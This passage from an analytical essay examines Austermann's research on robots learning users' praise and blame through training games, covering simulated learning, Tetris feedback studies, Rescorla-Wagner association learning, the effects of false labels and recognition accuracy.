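| Teaching was enjoyable | 4.19 | 4.10 | 4.19 | 4.37 |
| The robot understood my feedback | 4.73 | 4.19 | 3.10 | 4.19 |
| The robot learned through my feedback | 4.64 | 3.19 | 2.55 | 4.46 |
| The robot adapted to my way of teaching | 4.55 | 3.37 | 2.55 | 4.36 |
| I could teach in a natural way | 3.82 | 3.91 | 3.46 | 4.36 |
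| I always knew which instruction or reward to give | 4.00 | 3.91 | 3.10 | 4.09 |

On the printed questionnaire, 1 means full agreement, so Austermann presumably reversed the scores for her results. Her description of the sessions supports this.

The last row is the most relevant to the agreement condition. People were less sure what to do in Connect Four than in Pairs. Instructions were banned in both games, so the ban does not explain the difference. With only ten participants and no reported significance test, the ratings alone are weak evidence, but they fit what people said, since someone who answers a move with "is this good?" evidently does not know whether it is.

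The low ratings for learning and adapting are harder to interpret. Austermann designed "Find Same Images" and "Dog Training" so that the robot visibly improved, which could account for much of the gap. She also concludes that users are less motivated to finish the training when the task is hard to judge. The enjoyment ratings do not support this, since Connect Four scored the same as "Find Same Images".

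Connect Four could still work as a training task if the robot faced only positions with an obvious best move. The program could set up positions in which the AIBO can complete a line of four or has to block the opponent's line of three. The robot would make the right move or miss it, and the program would then set up a new position. Each position would be an atomic task, and most people could judge the robot's move at a glance.

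### Pairs and bad luck

In Pairs, all the cards start face down, and the robot turns over two at a time. Matching cards stay face up, and the others go back face down. The goal is to find all the pairs in as few turns as possible. The AIBO chose cards by looking and pointing at them, and participants were asked to give only praise and blame.

Austermann classes the game as easy because the user only has to see whether the two pictures match. This holds if users judge the result of a turn, but they might instead judge the decision behind it, and in the first few turns a mismatch is just bad luck. With *n* pairs face down and nothing yet known, the second card matches the first with probability 1/(2*n* − 1). In an eight-pair game, even a perfect player would fail on the first turn 14 times out of 15.

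The program treats the user's response to a mismatch as blame. A user who thinks about the odds may say nothing, or offer consolation such as "bad luck, try again", which the program would store as blame. Later in the game, a mismatch can be a real mistake. If the robot turns over a teapot and the other teapot was face up two turns ago, the robot should have remembered where the other one was.

The participants do not seem to have found this confusing. They were about as sure of what to do in Pairs (3.91) as in "Find Same Images" (4.00), so most of them probably just compared the pictures. Austermann does not give separate figures for early and late mismatches, so it is unclear whether people reacted differently to bad luck and forgetfulness. The low rating for learning in Pairs (3.19) may partly reflect the role of chance, because praise cannot teach a robot to guess face-down cards.

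A designer could easily remove the doubt by having the program track which cards have been face up and use a mismatch as an example of blame only if the robot had already seen the matching card. Alternatively, the game could begin by showing all the cards for a few seconds, which would make every mismatch at least partly a failure of memory. Early matches need some care too, because the program has the position of every card and the AIBO would look as if it were cheating if it found pair after pair from the start.

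### From the floor to the screen

Austermann moved the training from the floor to a screen mainly because virtual tasks do not depend on the robot's physical abilities. An AIBO can pick up only small cylindrical objects with its mouth, and it has to approach them very precisely. The screen also meets the remaining requirement, that the robot must not misread the state of the task. When a robot on the floor misses a brick without detecting the error, the program calculates *g* for the intended move, while the user judges the move they saw.

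Virtual tasks also make experiments easier to compare. Austermann could give every participant the same conditions and have the AIBO and the much larger humanoid do identical chores, which would have been impossible with real cups and toys. An owner could also train the robot at home in front of a television or computer.

Putting the task on a screen introduces a new problem, because the user may find it hard to see which of six pictures a small robot dog is pointing at. The games solve this with coloured frames. In the living-room task, a paw or hand icon moves to the object, and the robot makes a matching gesture.

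### Prompts without words

The "virtual living room" extends the method to commands. It uses pictures, such as a dirty carpet or a darkened room, to show the person what to ask for without suggesting any wording. The screen shows a thought bubble with an icon for wishes that a change in the room cannot express, such as having a coffee.

The agreement condition still applies, but the program and the user now also have to agree on which command the scene calls for. Each participant had a sheet showing the room in its correct state and had to tell the robot to restore it. Only one thing was wrong in each scene, which made the task atomic. The sheet also showed three people, and participants chose names for them so that they could ask the robot to phone them. The robot's deliberate mistakes were obvious, such as switching off the light when the user had asked for coffee. A new scene appeared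 after the user's feedback, so a mistake did not leave a second thing to fix.

Austermann also asked the participants to give each instruction only once unless the robot asked them to repeat it. This largely ruled out the finer instructions that had appeared in the pilot study. Owners at home may not follow this rule, so the fact that this study ran smoothly is not strong evidence that the scenes alone prevent the sub-goal problem.

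The pictures left people free to phrase their commands in different ways. On average, plain commands made up 75% of those given to the humanoid and 61% of those given to the AIBO, while about 10% and 8% contained a question. Indirect remarks such as "it is too dark here" accounted for 3% and 4%. The scenes were silent, but the written instructions may have encouraged direct commands, because they included the examples of telling the robot to put a toy car "into the box" and asking it to "clean" a dirty floor. Participants could not copy this wording directly, though, since the instructions printed in the thesis are in English and ask people to speak Japanese to the robot.

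A picture can also suggest the wrong command. A user might respond to a picture of a dark room by asking the robot to open the curtains, and the program would store this as a way of asking for the light. In this study, Austermann again asked the participants whether they had always known which instruction or reward to give, but her published results do not include their answers.

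## Why must the robot appear to make progress?

In "Find Same Images", Austermann had the AIBO choose correctly more often and find the right picture faster as the session went on. This planned improvement, or simulated learning, makes it look as if the user's feedback is teaching the robot the game.

The researcher presented the games as teaching to encourage people to give feedback, which would be hard to believe if the robot never improved. She also wanted natural recordings. If users knew that the robot was really learning to understand their feedback, they might try to help by speaking slowly, using simple sentences or repeating the same phrase. The feedback model would then reflect how people talk to a speech recogniser instead of how they teach. Simulated learning avoids this by giving users a believable but false account of what the robot is learning.

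This reasoning assumes that visible progress convinces users their feedback works, and that believing this keeps them giving feedback. The questionnaires are relevant to the first assumption, while the best evidence on the second comes from other researchers' experiments with Tetris.

### What the ratings can and cannot separate

The statement "The robot learned through my feedback" received average ratings of 4.64 out of 5 for "Find Same Images" and 4.46 for "Dog Training", the two tasks designed to show improvement, compared with 3.19 for Pairs and 2.55 for Connect Four. The two high-scoring tasks were also the only ones that allowed instructions, so simulated learning may not fully explain their scores. A user who says "further to the right" and sees the AIBO move to the right can see that the teaching worked, whether or not the robot makes fewer errors later. *Human Engagement Providing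 Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a similar gap in other research, where studies of people's commitment as teachers had mostly ignored what type of advice they gave.

Pairs and "Dog Training" both averaged 4.19 on "The robot understood my feedback", yet "Dog Training" scored 1.27 points higher on learning. Users of Pairs seem to have felt that the robot understood their praise and blame but learned little from it. Visible improvement would explain that difference, though people who are not allowed to give instructions might also feel less like teachers. Ten whole-number ratings cannot average 4.64, and the published figures look like averages over eleven people.

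The living-room study is a useful check because its robots both improved and took commands. Under either explanation, users should have felt that their teaching worked. The AIBO scored 4.3 for learning through feedback, but the humanoid scored only 3.2, about the same as Pairs. The difference between the robots was not significant. Still, the humanoid's score suggests that a planned fall in errors does not guarantee that people will believe the robot is learning from their feedback.

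A cleaner test would use four versions of "Find Same Images", varying only whether the robot improves and whether instructions are given.

### Do people give more feedback when they see progress?

In *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012), students trained a program to play Tetris by pressing one key for good moves and another for bad ones. The program learned to predict the trainer's feedback and normally chose the move with the highest predicted feedback. In the first experiment, 27 students knew the program was learning from them, while 30 believed they were judging a recording of a learning program.

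If people give feedback because they think it works, the second group should have given less. The groups did not differ significantly, and a Bayes factor of 4.67 provided fairly substantial evidence for no difference. Knox and colleagues, who consider it ethically questionable to deceive trainers for better performance, took this result as a reason to tell people the truth.

The result counts against Austermann's second assumption, but it doesn't show that visible progress is useless. Both groups watched a program that was improving, so the experiment varied what people believed about their role, not what they saw. The instructions also asked everyone to press a key whenever the program made a good or bad move, and the students did so very often, which left little room for a difference between the groups. An owner at home has no such instruction and may stop talking.

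In the second experiment, Knox and colleagues told people to give feedback only if they felt it was necessary, and made some programs play worse when feedback became rare. They analysed 79 trainers in three groups:

- For 19 trainers, the program always chose the move it predicted they would like best.
- For 30, it became more likely to choose a mediocre or very bad move when the trainer's recent feedback dropped. The measure gave so much weight to the latest move that one silence after a long run of feedback cut it from 1 to 0.2.
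- For the other 30, the program's lapses followed another trainer's record, so they had no connection with the person watching.

Across all 79 trainers, the amount of feedback did not differ significantly between groups. The researchers then looked only at trainers whose programs had learned to play reasonably well, since a deliberate lapse is hard to notice in a program that already plays badly. Among these, the ten trainers whose own silence triggered the lapses gave more feedback than the 16 with the steady program, but the difference was only marginally significant (*p* < 0.1). *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents it as an established finding that worse behaviour elicits more feedback, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

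The programs that misbehaved also did not learn to play as well. This would not be a problem in Austermann's training task, because her robot can already play the game and only needs to learn the signals. When it makes a mistake on purpose, the person's reaction gives it a useful example of blame.

Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) tested the effect of visible progress more directly in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*. They put a similar Tetris program on the internet and let people train it as often as they liked for seven days. Sixteen trainers saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a bar chart of the lines the program had cleared in each game so far, and 19 saw a chart of how uncertain it was about its moves. The program counted as uncertain when the current position was unlike any the trainer had already given feedback on.

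| Compared with trainers who saw only the game | Performance chart | Uncertainty chart |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |
| Moves during training | 5.7 times | 2.7 times |
| Key presses as feedback | 1.7 times | 3.9 times |

The performance chart clearly kept people at the task, but trainers who saw it gave only about 30% as much feedback per move (1.7 divided by 5.7) as those who saw no chart. This figure is rough, because it divides one average by another and people tend to give less feedback late in a long training period. It suggests that visible progress makes people stay longer without making them respond to a larger share of the moves. The evidence that the chart increased total feedback is also modest. Li and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction, and the reported *p* = 0.03 would become about 0.06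 in a two-tailed test.

The uncertainty chart produced more feedback per move, but some of it may have meant very little. Li and colleagues suspected that trainers pressed keys just to bring the bars down. To test this, they took the records of trainers who had seen no chart and added random praise or blame to some of the moves that had received no feedback. Adding it to 25% of those moves closely reproduced the average uncertainty and final performance of the group that saw the chart. Such reactions would be bad examples in a training task, because the robot needs to record what people do when they have an opinion. A robot that asks for a response after every move could cause the same problem.

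In a study of 85 people, Li, Hung and colleagues also found that social feedback from the program, intended to make trainers competitive, led them to train longer and give more feedback (*Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents*). This fits the result for the performance chart, although competition is a different incentive from seeing a pupil improve.

None of these experiments used a robot that faked its progress, and we cannot tell from key presses whether people would speak less naturally if they knew the robot was faking. The case for simulated learning is therefore strongest where users can leave whenever they want, as an owner can at home by switching the robot off. Austermann's participants, by contrast, had agreed to take part in an experiment.

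### Progress uses up the mistakes

As the robot makes fewer mistakes, it also gets fewer chances to record blame.

Suppose a robot makes 40 moves in a session, with 7, 5, 3 and 1 errors in successive blocks of ten. These 16 errors are chances to record blame, and 12 of them fall in the first half. Users in the study with four games gave an average of 3.43 signals per action while the robot waited for feedback. At that rate, the 16 errors would produce about 55 signals of blame, with only three or four from the last ten moves.

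The total amount of feedback would probably fall too, even if the user stayed just as interested. Under the free rule in the pilot study, people responded to 96.4% of bad actions and 47.9% of good ones. At those rates, they would respond to about 8.2 of the ten moves in the first block and about 5.3 in the last. A designer might mistake this drop for boredom when the robot was only making fewer bad moves. The drop could be smaller in a task presented as teaching if that makes people more willing to praise.

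A falling error rate also makes the labels depend on time. In the example, 12 of the 16 errors come in the first half and 16 of the 24 good moves in the second. Labelling every move in the first half as blame and every move in the second as praise, without observing the user at all, would be right for 28 of the 40 moves, or 70%. The software could therefore mistake anything else that changes steadily during the session for a sign of praise or blame. If the user's voice becomes quieter through tiredness, for example, the software may associate a quiet voice with praise. Loudness is a particular risk because Austermann's software uses it as one of the features for analysing tone, and she expected blame to be louder than praise on average.

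### Habits that appear late

The shortage of late mistakes matters most if people change how they scold during the session. Austermann looked for such changes in the living-room study by comparing the first five minutes of command training with the whole of it and with the last five minutes. Commands did not change significantly for either robot. Feedback to the humanoid did seem to change:

| Feedback to the humanoid | First five minutes | Whole command phase | Last five minutes |
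|---|---|---|---|
| Blame that included an explanation | 27% | 35% | 75% |
| Feedback that was personal, such as "thank you" | 35% | 53% | 62% |

The evidence for the rise from 27% to 75% is weak. Austermann's significance test compares the first five minutes with the whole phase, not the last five minutes, and gives *p* = 0.071. The equivalent test for personal feedback gives *p* = 0.091. Both values are marginal, and she describes the results as hard to interpret.

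The 75% is also doubtful because it may come from only two people. Its standard deviation is 35.36 percentage points, exactly what two people would produce if one explained every scolding and the other explained half. Other combinations would also fit, but very few users may have had anything left to scold, since the humanoid improved at the same simulated rate as the AIBO.

The AIBO had stopped making mistakes by the end, so its users gave no blame with explanations in the last five minutes. Nobody can tell from the recordings whether they would have begun to explain more, as the humanoid's users perhaps did. Personal feedback is easier to follow to the end because much of it is praise, and a robot that has "learned" its task keeps earning praise. An experiment with a steadily improving robot can therefore miss changes in how users blame it, even if it captures changes in how they praise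 it.

Austermann suggests that people gave the humanoid more explanations because its progress made it seem more intelligent. If so, people's feedback depends partly on how skilled the learner appears, and simulated learning changes the behaviour that the robot is recording. That would be a reason to show progress, because the owner will later deal with a robot that really improves, but also to keep some mistakes until after the user has noticed the progress.

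### How fast and how long

Slow improvement yields more examples of blame, but it makes people impatient. In the living-room study, Austermann set the robots to improve relatively slowly because the command-learning algorithm needed a lot of data. Participants spent about 45 minutes with the robot. They taught it 18 object names and then the commands, ten times each, with a five-minute break between the two parts.

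Agreement with "The robot took too much time to learn" averaged 3.6 out of 5 for the humanoid and 2.7 for the AIBO. The difference was not significant, but Austermann suggests that people were more dissatisfied with the same pace from the humanoid because they expected more of it. Designers may need to set the pace separately for each kind of robot.

A short session avoids some of this annoyance but may end before people have settled into their usual way of giving feedback. Austermann concludes that training must be long enough to cover changes as the user gets to know the robot. She also recommends several sessions if there are many commands and objects to learn, so that users do not become bored or stressed.

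### Other ways to schedule the mistakes

The designer can spread the errors differently without increasing their number. Each of these schedules has 16 errors in 40 moves:

| Schedule | Errors per block | Errors in the second half | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 4 | One long improvement |
| Late relapse | 7, 4, 1, 4 | 5 | Improvement, then a setback |
| New sub-task halfway | 6, 2, 6, 2 | 8 | Two shorter improvements |
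| Constant errors, faster choices | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 8 | A quicker robot that still makes mistakes |

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues note in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* that earlier research found people give plenty of feedback early in training and very little later. A robot whose mistakes fall steadily therefore makes most of them when users are most likely to respond. This schedule is also the easiest to believe, since people expect a learner to improve gradually.

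If the robot relapses late in training, it makes four errors instead of one in the last block, where new habits of blame would appear. But users may decide that their teaching has failed or that the robot is broken, and express frustration instead of their normal disapproval. The relapse therefore needs a visible cause, such as a harder set of pictures in which several umbrellas differ only in colour. Users must still be able to judge each choice at a glance, or some of the labels will be false.

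A new sub-task gives the robot a natural reason to start making mistakes again. It also removes the link between time and label in the example, because each half then has eight errors and 12 good moves. The living room suits this well because the robot can "learn" one command after another. Suppose there are eight commands of ten rounds each, and the robot gets the first four rounds of each command wrong. If the commands come one at a time, users see the robot master each one, while the program collects 32 examples of blame spread over the whole session. The order would have to vary a little, or users might notice that every new command goes wrong exactly four times.

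Constant errors would work only if users could see progress in some other way. "Find Same Images" already does this, because the AIBO finds the right picture faster over time. Signs of engagement may also help. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Engagement Communication on Learning from Demonstration* (2020), people rated how likely robots were to master skills being demonstrated to them, although none of the robots could learn. The average rating was 2.02 for robots that showed no engagement, 3.70 for those that showed attention, 4.40 for those that imitated the demonstration and 5.73 for those that did both.

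Those ratings measure what people expected of a robot, not whether they believed it had already learned from them. An attentive robot that keeps choosing the teapot may eventually look stupid. The robot still has to make fewer errors over time, so attention and speed are probably better used to let it improve more gradually than to replace improvement.

With any of these schedules, the designer should also tie the robot's improvement to what the user does. If errors fall at a fixed rate, the robot improves just as quickly for someone who says nothing, and a user could discover this by keeping quiet. The program could instead reduce the error rate only after rounds in which it detected speech or touch. It could also avoid repeating a mistake that just drew a reaction, so that a robot scolded for choosing the teapot tries something else the next time it sees the umbrella. Neither method requires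 the robot to understand the feedback.

Several short sessions would also make a relapse more plausible. A robot that had seemed to master the game on Monday could make a few mistakes on Thursday, and its owner would probably assume it had forgotten something. By then the owner would have had time to develop new ways of scolding it.

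## How does the robot learn from the recorded reactions, and how many false labels can it bear?

After a session, the robot has reactions labelled as praise or blame, but no transcript of what the user said. It still has to learn which signals recur and which label they go with. Austermann's program first groups reactions that sound or feel alike, then calculates how strongly to link each group to praise and to blame.

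### Grouping reactions without a transcript

For speech, the program uses hidden Markov models, which were the standard tool of speech recognition at the time. Such a model describes a sequence of sounds as a chain of hidden states, each of which tends to produce certain sounds. A program can calculate how likely the model is to have produced a given recording.

Two recognisers compete to match each utterance. One can describe it as any string of Japanese phonemes (the basic sounds of the language), using 43 ready-made models. The other matches it against models of whole phrases that the program has built for this user, and it starts with none. The phoneme recogniser fits almost any utterance reasonably well, but the phrase recogniser fits well only if the user has said something similar before.

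The program compares how well the phoneme string and the best-fitting known phrase match the sound, measured as log likelihood per 32-millisecond slice. If the phoneme string fits better by more than 0.00001, the program treats the phrase as new and joins the phoneme models to make a model of it. Otherwise it uses the utterance to retrain the known phrase's model. For example, it creates a model from the first "chigau" ("wrong") and retrains that model with later ones.

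Austermann chose this threshold using separate recordings that she had sorted by hand. She set it low, so that the program would sometimes create two models for one phrase but rarely merge two phrases into one model. Splitting a phrase is the safer mistake because the second stage can link both models of "chigau" to blame, but a single model that covers a compliment and a reproach is useless. The program built an average of 24.73 speech models per person, close to the average of 25.7 different expressions that participants had used, although this doesn't show that each model matched one expression.

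Tone of voice needs a different method because there were no ready-made models to start from. The program summarises the pitch and loudness of each utterance by features such as the average, the range and the typical change from one slice to the next. It then sorts the utterances with k-means clustering, which repeatedly assigns each item to the group with the nearest average and recalculates the averages. The program tries every number of groups from two to ten, keeps the number that gives the most compact and distinct groups, and trains one hidden Markov model on each group. It found an average of 4.49 tones per person.

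Touch is simpler because the AIBO's sensors register contact but not force. The program sorts touches into six kinds by location (head or back) and duration (under half a second, between half a second and one second, or longer).

### Linking each group to praise or blame

The second stage uses a rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allen Wagner published in 1972 to describe Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that a bell predicts food. In the robot's case, the user's signals take the place of the bell, and praise and blame take the place of the food. After each round, the link between a signal and praise changes by

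Δ*V* = *αβ*(*λ* − Σ*V*)

where

- Δ*V* is the change in the strength of the link;
- *α* is the learning rate for the signal, which Austermann fixes separately for speech, tone and touch;
- *β* is the learning rate for the outcome, here praise;
- *λ* is the maximum strength, which is 1 if the label of the round is praise and 0 if it is blame;
- Σ*V* is the combined strength of the links to praise of all the signals in that round.

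The program then does the same calculation for blame. The term in brackets is the difference between what happened and what the signals predicted, so the robot learns most when that difference is large.

For example, if the learning rate *αβ* is 0.2 and the user strokes the robot's head without speaking after each of four good moves, the link between the stroke and praise grows to 0.20, 0.36, 0.488 and then 0.590. This calculation ignores the missing speech. On the fifth good move, the user strokes the head and also says "yatta!" ("hooray!"). Because the stroke already predicts most of the praise, the new word gains only 0.2 × (1 − 0.590) = 0.082, whereas it would have gained 0.2 on its own.

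Psychologists call this effect blocking, and it is useful when people ramble. If a user reliably strokes the robot's head and adds a different remark every time, the program gives most weight to the stroke. But the robot may then learn little about the words, which are the only signal it gets when the owner calls from across the room.

Austermann partly compensates for this by having the program also learn which signals occur together. If "yatta!" often accompanies a stroke, a later stroke labelled as praise also strengthens the link between "yatta!" and praise, at a reduced rate. In principle, this would let the robot learn new expressions after training, when no game supplies the labels.

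To interpret a new reaction, the program finds the best-matching model for each signal, adds up the strengths of those models' links to praise and to blame, and chooses the larger total. The robot's name may be linked about equally to both, in which case the tone or an accompanying touch determines the result.

### When false labels are random

Suppose the signal with the 0.590 link was the word "good", and on the fifth round the user says it after a bad move because they overlooked the mistake. The program labels the round as blame. The link to praise falls by 0.2 × 0.590 to 0.472, a weakening that psychologists call extinction, and a link to blame starts at 0.2. The program will still interpret "good" as praise. After a second false label in a row, the links are almost equal, at 0.378 for praise and 0.360 for blame, and after a third the program interprets the word as blame.

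For a signal that occurs alone, the rule amounts to a vote in which recent labels count more. At a rate of 0.2, each label has 80% of the weight of the one after it, and the last three have nearly half the total weight between them. If false labels occur at random, the correct link is stronger on average as long as fewer than half of the labels are false. However, an unlucky run can still reverse the result. The table gives approximate chances, at any given moment, that a frequently used signal has the wrong meaning:

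| Share of false labels | Learning rate 0.2 | Learning rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Under 1% | Practically zero |
| 20% | 3% | Practically zero |
| 30% | 10% | Under 1% |
| 40% | 26% | 10% |

With a slower learning rate, the robot tolerates more random errors because it averages over more examples, but it also takes longer to adapt to a real change in the user's habits. Neither a slow nor a fast rate helps much with rare expressions, because if the user says something only once and the label is false, the robot has no other examples to correct it.

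### When false labels are systematic

False labels caused by the task tend to recur in the same situation. In the task with two stones and two fields, for example, a user who always scolds disobedience will scold a quarter of the robot's good moves.

Whether this matters depends on which words the user chooses. Suppose the robot makes 24 good moves and 16 bad ones, and the user says "chigau" to every mistake and every act of disobedience. The program labels "chigau" as blame 16 times and as praise six times, and will probably still learn that it means blame. But if the user uses a separate phrase for disobedience, such as "no, the red one!", that phrase occurs only after good moves, so the program always labels it as praise. After ten uses, its link to praise would be 0.89, and its link to blame would be zero. More training would strengthen the error. A stern tone that the program has already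 linked to blame might outweigh this false link.

This gets worse if the robot is planned to make fewer mistakes as the session goes on. If only one of the last ten moves is bad, about two out of every three times the same user says "chigau" will be after a good move. Because the rule gives recent labels more weight, even a word the program had learned correctly could start to drift towards praise. This is another reason to keep some deliberate mistakes until late in the session.

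So the share of false labels in the whole session is a poor predictor of how much they harm the robot's learning. A designer should check whether each signal also occurs often enough in rounds where its label is correct.

### Silence as a signal of its own

Austermann noticed that people were often consistent about when they gave no feedback. Some touched the robot only to praise it, and others ignored good moves but reliably corrected bad ones. The program therefore records "no speech" and "no touch" as signals and links them to praise or blame, as it does with other signals.

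Without this, the robot would learn nothing from a user's silence after a good move. If the robot made equal numbers of good and bad moves, and the user responded at the rates found under the pilot study's free rule, about 94% of the user's silences would follow good moves.

Coding each channel separately also helps when the user does react. If a user strokes the robot after good moves and never touches it after bad ones, both the scolding words and the absence of a stroke are evidence of blame.

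Silence is a riskier signal than a word because it can also mean that the user was distracted or unsure. Its meaning also varies between teachers. Electronics360 describes a Washington State University project in which people trained a virtual dog. The dog's algorithm also interpreted missing feedback, since a trainer may withhold a treat because the dog did something wrong. A robot with a fixed rule that silence means approval would misread such a trainer, but a robot that learns what silence means can link it to either praise or blame.

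### Can expectation entrench a false label?

When an utterance fits several known phrases about equally well, the program also takes into account which label it expects. This imitates the way people use context to understand unclear speech. Each candidate model gets a bias

*B* = 0.2 × (link to the expected label) − 0.8 × (link to the opposite label)

and the program combines this with *C*, a normalised measure of how well the model fits the sound:

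*D* = 0.8*B* + 0.2*C*

It then retrains the model with the highest *D*. The bias therefore has four times the weight of the sound, but only among models that fit well enough to be candidates.

In the earlier example, the user overlooks a mistake and says "good", so the program expects blame. If both the model of "good" and the model of a similar-sounding reproach fit the recording, the program has to choose between them. The model of "good" has a link of 0.590 to praise, and the model of the reproach has a link of 0.590 to blame. Their biases are −0.472 and 0.118 respectively, which gives the reproach an advantage of 0.472 in *D*. If *C* runs from 0 to 1, the sound can make a difference of at most 0.2, so the program will treat "good" as an example of the reproach however clearly the user said it. This protects the link between "good" and praise from the false label but makes the model of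 the reproach less accurate.

The bias can also preserve an early error. Suppose the user's first few uses of a compliment have false labels, and the program links the compliment's model to blame. Later the user says the compliment slightly differently. Because the threshold for new phrases is low, the program creates a second model, which it links correctly to praise. Whenever the program expects praise, the bias now favours the second model, so the first gets few of the correctly labelled examples that would weaken its link to blame. When the robot later interprets the compliment without knowing whether its move was good, it must choose between the two models by sound alone, and it may choose the wrong one.

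This can happen only if the program has two models of the same phrase. If it has just one, correctly labelled examples will reach that model and correct the link. Isolated errors are also less likely to persist, because Austermann required at least three examples to train a model and the program could delete models with fewer. So the bias is mainly dangerous when a false label recurs early in training. She did not test for this, but a designer could reduce the risk by switching on the bias only after each label has a good number of examples.

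### How well the robot recognised praise and blame

Austermann tested the program on the recordings of the ten people in the four-game study, using tenfold cross-validation separately for each person. The program trained on nine tenths of a person's recordings and classified the remaining tenth, repeating this until it had classified them all. Each test item was the whole reaction to one move.

| Signals used | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between users |
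|---|---|---|
| Speech, tone and touch | 95.97% | 3.30 |
| The same, without the expectation bias for speech | 93.95% | 5.33 |
| Speech and touch, without tone or bias | 90.33% | Not reported |
| Touch only | 88.17% | 11.77 |
| Tone only | 84.27% | 8.57 |
| Speech only | 83.53% | 8.30 |
| Speech only, without the bias | 77.42% | 13.12 |

Austermann and Yamada (2009) had already reported the top figure in a conference abstract. Always guessing praise would have scored about 55%, because that share of the test items was labelled as praise. The program misclassified similar shares of the praise (4.1%) and the blame (3.9%).

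Combining the signals clearly improved on speech or tone alone. The evidence that it improved on touch alone is weaker. Austermann reports *p* = 0.0514, but her *t* value shows that this is a one-tailed result, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.10. Adding tone and the bias to speech and touch did not produce a significant gain either. Three of the ten users already had perfect scores without them, and users with low scores benefited most. This could be a good reason to include tone in a product, since those users are the ones who would otherwise give up.

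One reason to treat the 95.97% figure with caution is that the weights in the bias formulas may suit these particular recordings. Austermann used separate data to choose the threshold for new phrases, but she says of the weights only that they worked best.

The more important reason is that the test labels came from the same log as the training labels. She does not report that anyone checked them against what the users meant, so the score measures how often the program agreed with the expected feedback. The score still implies that at most about 4% of the labels were randomly false, because the program could not have predicted such labels and nearly all of them would have counted as errors. But if a user always responded to a certain kind of good move with the same reproach, the program could learn to classify that reproach as praise, and the test would count each case as a success.

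Because all this learning took place offline, the program could go through the recordings up to three times, first to create the phrase models, then to assign each utterance to the best model, and finally to reassign utterances whose models it had deleted. A robot that learned during the game would have to group tones and retrain its models as it went along, and might do worse.

### What false examples cost in the command study

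The study in which people taught commands in the virtual living room gives a more direct measure of the damage. The program had to distinguish eight commands and the objects or places they referred to, and Austermann tested it on ten participants under three conditions:

| Training data | Test data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 84.45% |
| Raw | Cleaned | 80.89% |
| Raw | Raw | 75.61% |

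Cleaning removed clearly false examples, such as commands from people who had misread the scene, breaths that the software had taken for speech, and sounds like "hmm". Training with the false examples included raised the error rate by 3.56 percentage points, a relative increase of 23%.

The thesis does not count the false examples, but the last two rows allow a rough estimate. Both use the same kind of training data, so the further drop of 5.28 points comes from the examples that cleaning would have removed from the test. If the program got all of these wrong, they made up about 6.5% of the raw data, and if it got some right, they made up more. The method therefore tolerated at least one false example in 15 with a modest loss.

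Austermann considers 80.89% the best estimate of real-world performance, because a robot at home would have to train on raw data but should still recognise correct commands. The figure might be somewhat lower in practice, since the robot will also pick up breaths and hesitations after training.

Praise and blame may be more sensitive to false labels than commands are. A breath that the program stores as "clean the carpet" adds noise to one of eight commands, and there is no reason for the same error to recur with another command. With only two labels, a mislabelled reaction is always evidence for the opposite meaning. But people repeat their favourite expressions of praise and blame far more often than the ten times they taught each command, so there are more correct examples to outweigh the false ones. Austermann did not run the same three-way comparison for feedback, though it would have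 been easy to do by listening to the recordings and correcting the labels.

### Better recognition and wrong labels

Austermann attributes most of the recognition errors to a lack of examples. People who varied their wording often gave only one or two examples of an expression, so the program had to use the phoneme models without adapting them to the speaker's voice.

A designer in 2025 or 2026 could largely avoid this by using a pretrained speech encoder, a neural network that converts a recording into a list of numbers. Similar phrases and tones give similar numbers, so a small classifier could learn a user's signals from a few examples. A language model that accepts audio could interpret many common expressions without training on that user.

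Better recognition does not correct wrong labels. If the program has stored "no, the red one!" as praise, a better recogniser will more consistently treat the phrase as praise. A large network can also memorise individual false labels that the Rescorla-Wagner rule would average out.

A language model could also check the labels. If a user says "bad luck, try again" in a round labelled as blame, the model could flag the mismatch and the program could leave that round out of the training data. This would work for ordinary phrases, but not for a private catchphrase or a particular way of patting the robot, because the model has no independent way to judge what those mean.

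## How does the trainer's behaviour shape what the robot learns?

The trainer's habits of giving praise and blame shape the feedback model during the training task. When the robot later learns a new task, the model turns the trainer's reactions into reward, so those habits also affect what the robot learns from them.

Even if the robot recognises praise and blame perfectly, the trainer's behaviour can cause trouble later, when the robot learns from that feedback. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that a reward refers to what the robot has just done, that the same action in the same state earns the same reward on average, and that the robot should collect as much reward as possible. Studies of how people teach have found that human feedback often breaks these assumptions.

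### Praise for the next action

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, describes the "Sophie's Kitchen" experiment, in which 18 people tried to teach a virtual character called Sophie to bake a cake, and 17 succeeded. Sophie used Q-learning in a world with about 10,000 states. The teachers could send general feedback or click on an object to send feedback about that object.

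The instructions described these messages as feedback, but many people used them to tell Sophie what to do next. For eight participants, fewer than half of the object messages concerned the object Sophie had last used. The clearest sign was that 15 of the 18 people praised an empty bowl or baking tray that was still on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing useful with it yet, so they could only have been telling Sophie to use it.

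Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, call advice about future actions "guidance" and advice about past actions "feedback". Q-learning does not make this distinction, so if the user says "good" as the robot turns towards the bowl, the algorithm credits the robot's previous action. Austermann's system avoids this by treating anything the user says before a move as an instruction, but that works only if the robot pauses visibly between moves, which a robot wiping a table does not do.

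Sophie's teachers also gave much more praise than blame, with 69.8% of their messages positive on average. Most people favoured praise even in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage her, or that they stopped blaming her because she did not visibly react. If people praised Sophie to encourage her, a robot that treats praise as reward will strengthen some poor actions.

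In Austermann's pilot study, by contrast, the four participants gave slightly more blame than praise. They were directing a robot that fetched bricks, whereas Sophie's teachers were helping a beginner. People's preference for praise therefore seems to depend on the situation, so a designer should not build a fixed ratio of praise to blame into the robot.

### Silence as approval or disapproval

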